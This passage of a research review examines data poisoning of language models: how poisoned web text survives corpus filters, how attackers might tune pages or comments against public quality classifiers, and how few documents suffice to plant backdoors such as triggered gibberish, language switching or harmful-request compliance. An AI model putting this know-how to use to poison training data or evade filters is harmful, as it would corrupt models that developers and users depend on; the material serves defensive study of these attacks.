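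Raising the number of links on each page from five to 60 lowered survival under C4 from 49.2% to 28.6%, but had no effect under FineWeb, whose extraction tool had already discarded the links as navigation. C4's 49.2% was partly accidental, because the team had trained the generator on 19th-century scientific prose and C4's blocklist rejected about half the pages for discussing sexual selection. DCLM's classifier rejected every page in the original format, so learned classifiers do stop some nonsense, but the Iocaine scores show that they don't stop it reliably.

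### Poison with a proven effect

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the tools' output, so a high survival rate is not evidence that the text would damage a model. However, earlier researchers had shown that three other sets of documents in the study could each plant a backdoor.

The first set consists of film reviews containing a rare word, which train a sentiment classifier to make mistakes when the word appears. TrojanPuzzle targets models that complete code. SUDO uses a trigger to make a chat assistant answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The team paired each of the 2,625 poisoned documents with its clean original and compared how often the two versions passed the filters.

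| Attack | Pairs | Survival of poisoned text minus clean text, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 445 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | 2,000 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

The ranges cover different recipes and versions of the attacks. No recipe removed the poisoned text much more often than the clean text, and in some SUDO tests the clean text was removed more often. The Gopher rules alone kept TrojanPuzzle's poisoned text at a rate 8.3 to 10.0 points higher than the clean text, because the added material made short documents longer. They also kept SUDO's poisoned text slightly more often than the clean text, because it replaces brief refusals with full answers.

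These results are better evidence about filters than about pretraining. The attacks target smaller, specialised training sets, which nobody would normally filter with a web-text recipe, and an effect seen in those sets may not carry over to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, tested poison made for pretraining, and a quality classifier caught all of it. The poison was meant to help a dataset's owner find out whether somebody had trained a model on the dataset. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds documents that teach the model to connect the two without containing either.

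This is possible because training on a text changes a model's weights in a particular direction, which mathematicians call the gradient. The method first calculates the gradient g_secret that would teach a model the secret response. A program then adjusts the tokens of a poisoned document until its own gradient, g_poison, points in nearly the same direction. In other words, it tries to maximise

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

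which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on the finished document then pushes the model towards the secret, much as training on the secret itself would.

The method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which the team trained from scratch with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked how many tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. If the largest model had not trained on the poison, the probability of a match as good as the observed one would have been about 10⁻⁵⁵.

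The program chose tokens only for their effect on the model, so the documents are a jumble of word fragments, names and symbols. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran a quality classifier from NVIDIA's NeMo Curator software on them, it rated every one as low quality. They write that the poison is easy to filter out and that they did not try to disguise it. In their experiments, they inserted it into text that was already filtered, so it never went through a filtering recipe.

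The test does not cover DCLM's classifier or FineWeb-Edu's. Bouaziz and colleagues also don't report how much clean text the NVIDIA classifier rates as low quality, and a filter that rejects most documents can catch all the poison without being able to tell it from clean text. They propose perplexity as a second defence, but again give no clean-text figure to compare with the poison's.

Filters that assess the form of text can remove Winter Soldier's documents because they are garbled, but they have little basis for removing Poison Fountain's, which are fluent but wrong. The garbled poison has a demonstrated effect on pretraining, while the effect of the fluent poison is unknown, which makes the danger harder to assess.

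### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer a more general explanation of what these classifiers reward. They study classifiers of DCLM's type. Suppose such a classifier trains on equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, and tells them apart as well as possible. Its score for a document x is then

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

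where p_good(x) is the probability of finding such a document among the good examples and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it in ordinary web text. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives s = r / (1 + r), where r is the ratio p_good(x) / p_web(x). The ranking therefore depends only on that ratio.

A kind of document that is less common among the good examples can therefore score higher than a more common one, if it is rare enough on the web. Suppose one kind makes up 5% of the good examples and 5% of the web. Its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, so its ratio is 20 and its score is 0.95.

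A false statement changes the score only if it changes this ratio. Poison Fountain's imitation documentation probably resembles DCLM's good examples more than the average web page does, which would explain the 42.6% against 11.2%. The ratio may also explain why classifiers disagree so much about nonsense. When a page resembles neither the good examples nor ordinary text, both probabilities are tiny, and their ratio could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the page's meaning.

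Nait Saada and colleagues tested the idea by training 350-million-parameter models on text selected at different levels of strictness. They used several sets of good examples, including DCLM's combination. Stricter selection generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But beyond a certain point, it made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, except when those examples were science questions from the same test. This suggests that the classifier was not finding text like the good examples.

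They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a deeper sense. If it does, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict low-scoring text better than a model trained on low-scoring text. This mostly held when they deliberately degraded some documents by shuffling their tokens, but it did not hold for the classifier's scores. They conclude that the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of style or subject. A filter can still be useful without meeting this demanding definition of quality.

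*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, gives a practical example of this preference. Its team hid 35 documents of exam questions from standard AI tests in a large collection of web text, then ranked all the documents with four quality classifiers. The classifiers that make training more efficient tended to rank the exam questions higher because of their style, even though nobody wrote the questions to get past a filter. The team argues that DCLM's classifier in particular will increase the share of leaked test questions in a corpus.

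### What reaches released corpora

Ordinary harmful text also survives filtering. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used a language model to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the pages in each sample were labeled toxic, meaning that they promote harm rather than merely discuss it. The method missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a smaller set that experts had checked. Slanted sources get through as well. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles, all taken from the released FineWeb corpora. Most such pages are not poison by the definition used here, because nobody put them online to change a model, but they show that a page can promote harm or a government's line and still pass the filtering rules.

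The one confirmed case from the anti-AI tools is the tarpit page in FineWeb, which came from a public Nepenthes site. Common Crawl stored 53 pages from that site in four of its 2025 crawls. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, which could have included 36 of the pages, and found one. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The time recorded for the page in FineWeb matches the time on Common Crawl's copy to the second.

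One page is about the number expected from the reproduced recipe, which kept 3.0% of the site's archived pages in a separate test (3.0% of 36 is 1.1). This is a single case, but it is a useful check on that tool's survival rates because it compares them with a corpus that other people built.

Nobody can do the same check for Poison Fountain yet, because the service launched after the last crawl in the FineWeb release that the team searched. Common Crawl has since stored 14 Poison Fountain documents (ten code, four prose), so later corpora could include some. They would be hard to find by searching for their text, since the service generates new text for each request. Each defect that the three readers had confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses.

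## What does an attacker gain from having the exact filter?

Some of Poison Fountain's text passed filtering even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tuned it to a particular filter. An attacker with white-box access to the filter could score a draft, reword it and score it again thousands of times on an ordinary computer, without the developer noticing.

Without the filter, an attacker gets no feedback on a page unless the developer releases the corpus. Even then, if the page is missing, the attacker can't tell from the corpus whether the crawler skipped it, a rule removed it, or the classifier scored it too low.

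Researchers have only begun to measure how much attackers gain against curation recipes by scoring their own text privately, but they studied a similar problem in spam filtering twenty years ago.

### Earlier evidence from spam filters

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out the best strategy for a spammer who knows the filter completely. Their filter used naive Bayes, a standard method at the time. It gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights:

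S = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k

The constant b reflects how common spam is overall, and the filter blocks a message if S is above a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can calculate the easiest set of changes that brings S below the threshold.

The team tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam, and limited how much the spammer could change each message.

| Changes allowed per message | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter built to allow for the changes |
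|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words of up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words replaced with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding 20 words got every spam message through. Swapping in synonyms, which roughly preserves the meaning, worked almost as well. The filter in the last column recovered most of the loss, but Dalvi and colleagues had built the spammer's exact budget and method into it, which the designers of a real filter would have to guess.

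Lowd and Meek (2005) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that spammers rarely know a filter so well. They assumed a spammer could only send test messages to an account behind the filter and check which ones arrived. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but sets them differently.

In more than half of the successful runs, the spammer found a disguise that needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. This took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the spammer's word list. Knowing the exact filter would have saved the spammer many test messages but only a few word changes per message.

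In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study using the same mail, Lowd and Meek also tested spammers who got no feedback, and measured how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Feedback available to the spammer | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
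| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The top row gives the best result from educated guessing. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because spammers had already padded so much of their mail with them that they had become a sign of spam. With the most feedback, a spammer needed about a quarter as many words against naive Bayes as with no feedback, and about a sixteenth as many against maximum entropy. A spammer who had the weights could do at least as well without sending any test messages.

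A curation filter has no equivalent of the test account. The attacker is in the position of the top row if the filter is secret, and in the position of the bottom row or better if it is public. Publishing a curation filter therefore gives attackers feedback they could not otherwise get, whereas publishing a spam filter mainly saves spammers some work, because they could learn much the same thing by sending mail.

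Keeping only the weights secret may not help much, though. Lowd and Meek point out that anyone with a naive Bayes filter's exact training data and settings could work out its weights. A developer who withholds a classifier but publishes its training examples lets attackers build a close copy.

The word counts in these studies don't apply to DCLM's fastText classifier, because the spam filters add up weights and fastText averages them. Nine well-chosen words lower a spam total by the same amount whether the message has 50 words or 5,000, but they change an average less as the document gets longer.

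### Rewriting a whole page

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style alone affects the scores of public quality classifiers. They had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight language model, rewrite 100,000 randomly sampled FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep every fact, add none, and stay close to the original length. Then they scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that NVIDIA made for Nemotron-CC.

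| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Documents that went from rejected to accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% or 7% |
| NVIDIA's "Mixtral" version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA's "Nemotron" version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a cut-off of 3. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper reports about 7% in its summary and 6% in its detailed results. At a stricter cut-off of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still wrongly accepted about 1% of the rewritten documents.

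All of these reversals turned a rejected document into an accepted one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report how many went the other way, although rewriting can lower a score. In their examples, a lesson on binary code fell from 4.17 to 4.15, while a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went up from 0.52 to 2.76. The rewritten review had a heading and a more formal tone, but it was still about steeping times. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to the nearest whole number, so the review would now pass.

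Most of the rewritten pages still failed, but an extra 6% or 7% of documents is a lot for a filter this strict. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text, so the rewriting might increase the amount accepted by more than half. The comparison is rough because the 9% is a share of tokens, not documents, and any documents that passed before the rewriting but failed after it would reduce the gain.

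In a second test, with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, FineWeb-Edu's average score rose in every area.

Some of the problem comes from the ratings the classifier learned to imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people score each of 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and had a newer version of Llama 3 do the same. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

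The rewriting model received no scores from the classifiers, so this was not a white-box attack, even though the classifiers are public. An attacker can achieve the 6% or 7% by knowing roughly which style a classifier favours, and a secret classifier of the same type might be just as easy to influence. An attacker who could check each version against the filter before publishing it should do better, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

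### Adding comments to other people's pages

Few attackers control many pages that crawlers collect, but anyone can try to leave comments on such pages. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion probability of 0.13% for this route, based on a scan of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and on planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words.

A chance of 0.13% matters because a corpus starts from billions of pages. For comparison, Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random (250 divided by 0.0013). Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, assuming that the crawler later collected every page.

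Both figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. A page can display comments without letting a stranger add one. In a separate count of comment platforms, only about 23% of the pages had a form that anyone could use without an account. The team posted comments only on test sites on its own machines, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which would delete some comments before a crawler arrived.

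The team also looked at advertisements, which can put an outsider's text on a very large number of pages. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load the advertisements. Knowing the quality classifier would not help an attacker who uses advertisements, because the text never reaches the classifier.

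Graf and colleagues then tested whether feedback from the public recipe would help an attacker write better comments. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 act as the attacker and told it to spread a false claim, defame a public figure, or confuse a future model about its own identity. In each round, the model wrote a comment, the team put it on a simulated page and ran the page through the whole recipe, and the model used the results in its next attempt. The comments' survival rate did not rise significantly from round to round.

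This is the most direct test so far of how much an open recipe helps an attacker, but it has no comparison group that ignored the filters. From the first round, the team asked GPT-4.1 to write text that would pass the filters, so the experiment only compares early attempts with later ones.

A comparison from the test behind the 0.13% estimate also suggests that a comment's content matters little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the planted question-and-answer pairs. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant.

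### Why rewording a comment changes so little

A likely explanation is that the recipe scores the whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it. Graf and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from how fastText calculates a score.

Classifiers like DCLM's and Olmo 3's depend on the mean contribution of a page's items, which are its words and pairs of neighbouring words. If a page has N items with a mean of m, and somebody adds k items with a mean of a, the new mean is

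m′ = (N·m + k·a) / (N + k)

Take an invented page of 1,000 items that average 0.20, and suppose that the mean has to reach 0.10 for the page to pass. Somebody adds a comment of 40 items, or about 20 words. If the comment suits the classifier badly, its items might average −1.0:

(1,000 × 0.20 − 40 × 1.0) / 1,040 = 0.154

If the attacker has tuned it well, they might average +0.5:

(1,000 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.5) / 1,040 = 0.212

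The page passes either way. It would still pass with a comment as long as the planted question-and-answer pairs (about 74 items), because the two results would be 0.117 and 0.221.

Tuning the comment's wording helps only if the page is already close to the cut-off. With the 40-item comment, a page whose own mean is above 0.144 passes with either version, and a page below 0.084 fails with either.

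Real pages can be much further from the cut-off. In an example from Graf and colleagues, a page on education and jobs scored 0.0030 with an added comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The cut-off for that topic was 0.00001, about 300 times lower. Under the fastText formula, the page's mean was about −5.8 and the cut-off about −11.5. If the comment made up 7% of the page, its items would have to average roughly 80 below the rest to lower the page's mean to the cut-off.

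The other filters also work on whole pages. The general rules and the English-language filters removed about 88% of the pages before the quality classifier scored any. Rewording a short comment won't get a page through these filters if the page is in German or is several hundred words too short.

An attacker who controls the whole page, however, supplies nearly all the items, so a page averaging −1.0 fails the same cut-off of 0.10 and one averaging +0.5 passes easily. White-box access should therefore be more useful to a website's owner than to someone commenting on the site.

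This is an inference from the formula, but two experiments fit it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote entire documents, and the scores changed. Zhang and colleagues changed the format of entire pages of nonsense, and removing the full stops was enough to make most of them fail FineWeb's rules. Neither team revised its text in response to the filter's scores, so a direct comparison between owners and commenters is still missing.

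Unlike commenters, site owners also need crawlers to visit sites that may be new and obscure, and they need many distinct pages, because near-duplicate removal would reduce a hundred copies of a well-tuned page to one.

The revision experiment also tested only the wording of comments, but an attacker could use the filters to choose pages as well. In the test behind the 0.13% estimate, only 5.5% of the pages passed the filters, mostly for reasons unrelated to the planted text. An attacker who could tell in advance which pages would pass could raise that share to at most 100%, about an 18-fold gain.

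Graf and colleagues warn that Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb disclose both their exact data sources and their tools, and that an attacker could use both. They leave open how much this would help. If an attacker gains more from choosing which pages to poison than from choosing the words to put in them, hiding the classifier while releasing the corpus would remove only part of the risk.

### When the attacker gets the filter

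White-box access to the filter helps an attacker only if they have it before the crawler collects the page. DCLM's own pool was collected before its classifier was released, so the released classifier could not have helped an attacker poison that pool or any model trained on the ready-made corpus, however recent the model is.

The risk begins when somebody runs the released classifier on newer pages, as seems to have happened with FineWeb-Edu's 2025 additions. Li and colleagues name WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 as later work that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods. Such reuse doesn't always create a risk. OLMo 2's web text, for example, came from the old pool.

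An attacker can exploit an exact filter only between its release and the last crawl that goes into a corpus filtered with it. Olmo 3 had no such period, but there would be one if anybody applied its classifier to later crawls. Even then, only the recent part of the corpus would be at risk, because nobody can add pages to Common Crawl's earlier snapshots.

Lowd and Meek found that frequently retraining a spam filter was the only effective defence they tried, because the words spammers relied on soon stopped working. Developers who reuse a released classifier may lose this defence. Its weights are fixed, so a page tuned to it in 2024 will get the same score in 2026. This helps an attacker who has to wait a year or more for the next corpus and cannot adjust the page after seeing the result.

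### What an open filter leaves unknown

A high-scoring page can enter the corpus only if the crawler visits it. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' crawlers and note that these crawlers may differ in which pages they visit and how often.

The cut-off can also move. DCLM's recipe keeps the top 10% of documents that reach the classifier, so the score a page needs depends on the other pages in the collection. Suppose 10% of one year's pages score above 0.020. If writing in the style of a chatbot becomes more common, 15% of the next year's pages might score above 0.020, and the cut-off would rise, perhaps to 0.030. A page that scored 0.025 would pass in the first year but fail in the second, although neither the page nor the classifier had changed.

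Developers can also change the percentage of text they keep. Li and colleagues used a stricter cut-off than the top 10% for the web text in the last part of their largest training run. An attacker can allow for such changes by writing text that scores well above the published cut-off, but this further restricts what the text can contain.

Mixing adds more uncertainty. For the same run, Li and colleagues combined their 3.8 trillion tokens of web text with code and mathematics to make 4.1 trillion, but trained the model on only about 2.5 trillion. If they drew documents at random and without repeats, each document in the collection had roughly a 60% chance of being used in training.

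Developers often settle the mix by experiment, which makes it hard to predict. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code and other selected sources. This raised the average test score from 23.7 to 25.9 for models trained on C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for models trained on their own corpus. Developers with a weaker web filter would therefore have reason to use less web text, and so less of whatever an attacker had put in it.

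With Olmo 3's quality tiers, an attacker cannot tell whether the recipe will drop a poisoned page or show it to the model seven times.

The attacker also needs text that still poisons the model after being tuned to pass the filter. Bouaziz and colleagues think that further work could make their garbled documents harder to detect, but if the documents had to read well, the method could no longer use many of its current token combinations. Plain false claims don't have this problem, because an attacker can usually state one in whatever style the classifier scores highly.

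### Whether text tuned to one filter passes another

An attacker who targets a model with a secret filter has to tune text on a public filter instead, which helps only if that text also does well on the secret one.

The filtering of OLMo 2's web text and Reflection's tests both suggest that classifiers often disagree about ordinary text. They might agree more about text tuned to pass a filter, because an attacker could look for features that many classifiers score highly, such as a clear explanatory style.

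Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz provide some support for that possibility, since the same change of style raised the average score on all three of their classifiers. However, all three use the same embedding model to turn a page into numbers, so a rewrite that raises one classifier's score is likely to raise the others. The result is weak evidence about fastText classifiers such as DCLM's, which don't use this kind of embedding model.

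An experiment reported in *Gaperon*, by contrast, suggests that knowing the exact filter can help an attacker. DCLM's classifier ranked every hidden question from two standard tests, MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, in the top 5% of documents, so all of them would have passed a top-10% cut-off. The other classifiers did not all favour exam questions so strongly, so a style that is almost certain to pass one filter may have no such advantage with another.

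The spam studies come closer to testing transfer. Lowd and Meek trained two filters of the same basic design on the same mail, then tested the same four lists of guessed words against both. A list drawn from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where a spammer needed 112 words from it, but worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735. A list drawn from Usenet, an early internet discussion system, was the worst against naive Bayes and the best against maximum entropy.

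Text that passes a recipe's classifier can still fail the recipe's other steps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DCLM's classifier on its own accepted much of Poison Fountain's prose, but the full recipe rejected nearly all of it. An attacker who prepares for one recipe can check the text against its rules as well as its classifier, but another recipe may reject the text at a step that the first one doesn't have.

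None of these studies tuned text to one public classifier and scored it with several others, which would directly test whether the tuning transfers. Transfer probably depends on how much the classifiers' training examples have in common. DCLM's classifier and Olmo 3's share two sources of good examples, so text tuned to one has a reasonable chance of passing the other. An attacker has much less information about a classifier if the company labels its own training examples and doesn't describe them.

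## How many poisoned documents does a model need?

The danger of a 0.13% inclusion probability depends on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model. Until late 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look much safer than small ones.

### The percentage assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training tokens, which they thought was practical because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the copies that developers download, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's training data. Multiplying the two gives just under 0.3% of that data. The same attack would probably reach a smaller share of the newer Dolma 3 dataset, because much less of it comes from Wikipedia.

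The amount of text in 0.1% of the training data depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and an attacker who needs 0.1% of them must supply 12 million. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attacker needs 260 million tokens, or about 200,000 pages of the average length in DCLM-Baseline.

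Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens of poison. Lowering the rate reduced both the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data, so the experiments could not show which of the two determines whether an attack works. Their simplest backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, still worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

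### 72 models with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training data grew, so the poisoned fraction fell. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

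They used a gibberish backdoor too, because they could test for it during pretraining. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the team gave a model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations:

increase = perplexity with trigger − perplexity without trigger

The team considered an attack successful if the increase was above 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

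The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 poisoned documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

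The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total. For the largest model, that is about 1/600 of the number needed under the 0.1% assumption.

The poison fraction cannot explain these results. The backdoor failed in a 600-million-parameter model that trained on half the usual data with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked in the 13-billion-parameter model with 250, even though the smaller model's poison fraction was about 17 times higher.

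In the main comparison, however, model size and clean data grow together. If larger models learn from fewer examples, that could hide the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects, because they vary the clean data fourfold while the model stays the same size. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show the backdoor appearing after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter models, whatever the amount of clean data, and after roughly 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter models. The team did not repeat this check with the two larger sizes.

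The term "near-constant" in the study's title is also somewhat loose. In the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after training on about 110 of them. The smallest model began at about 75%, after about 190 documents, and ended with an increase of about 240, roughly half that of the others. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared.

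The finding applies to backdoors. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), general damage to a model does depend on the poison fraction.

### Why the number might matter more than the fraction

Training software processes documents in batches. For each batch, it averages the documents' gradients and adjusts the model's weights once, which is one gradient step. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random over 100,000 batches, nearly every one is the only poisoned document in its batch, so the model takes about 250 poisoned steps, and adding clean batches does not change that number.

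Their evidence comes from Pythia, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. The team resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and added the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%).

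At a given density, the model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned samples, however many clean batches separated the poisoned ones. At higher densities it needed more poisoned samples. This fits the hypothesis, because packing the same samples into fewer batches gives the model fewer training steps on them.

Another of their experiments shows that the number of steps cannot be the only factor. The team took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each on fully poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the amount of clean data they had already processed made little difference. Four batches of 1,024 samples provide only four steps but contain about 4,100 poisoned samples. A step with more poison evidently teaches the model more, though less than proportionally.

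*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. It asks how strong a trigger, α, has to be for the backdoor to work when a fraction π of the data is poisoned. If the neuron can't learn new features of its input, the answer is

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

and if it can, the answer is

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the poison fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the first formula requires a trigger 100 times as strong, and the second requires one only 10 times as strong. A network that learns features can build a detector for the trigger, so dilution weakens the attack much less. The second formula still depends on the fraction, so the model explains a weak dependence on dilution but leaves open whether a fixed number of documents would work in a corpus of any size.

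### Poison in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is cheap enough for researchers to vary the clean data much more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger, and mixed in between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the backdoor worked. The team fitted an equation to the success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

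success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The attack has the same success rate on two datasets when 0.86^β × ln(n) is the same for both. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln(n) by 5/3, and ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) is about 3.4, so an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples for the larger dataset. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit the same results.

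The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the training settings. In experiments fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In a separate test on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. An outsider would not usually know the learning rate.

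*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern with a much higher threshold, using 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden action in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. Success showed no steady trend with the poison fraction, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

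Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered 72% of Michael's everyday questions in German, but never answered other users in German.

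In the poisoned examples, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean examples contain the task without the name, which resolves the ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to associating German with the task and with the name. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 0.76. As the clean data grows further, the last term shrinks towards zero and L comes to depend only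 on the number of poisoned examples.

The formula stopped matching the real models once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Below that level, extra clean data weakened the backdoor again. This result comes from fine-tuning, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. It may not carry over, because the successful gibberish attacks also had less than one poisoned example per batch, as web-scale pretraining nearly always does.

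### A planted preference at fixed rates

For their own training runs, Graf and colleagues went back to poisoning a fixed percentage of the data. They pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, with 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens poisoned. The poison was a set of short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and it had no trigger. The team checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the first company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

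At the 0.1% rate, poisoning raised this figure by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest. But the largest model received 20 times as much poison as the smallest, 520,000 tokens compared with 26,000, so its larger rise doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more vulnerable. Nor do these runs test whether a fixed amount of poison works at every size.

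Some pairs of runs happen to contain similar amounts of poison, which allows a rough check.

| Parameters | Poison fraction (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |

In the first pair, the effect is about the same even though the fractions differ tenfold, as one would expect if only the amount of poison mattered. In the second pair, the more diluted poison had a weaker effect, and the small difference in amount probably can't fully explain that. The comparison is too crude to show whether only the amount matters.

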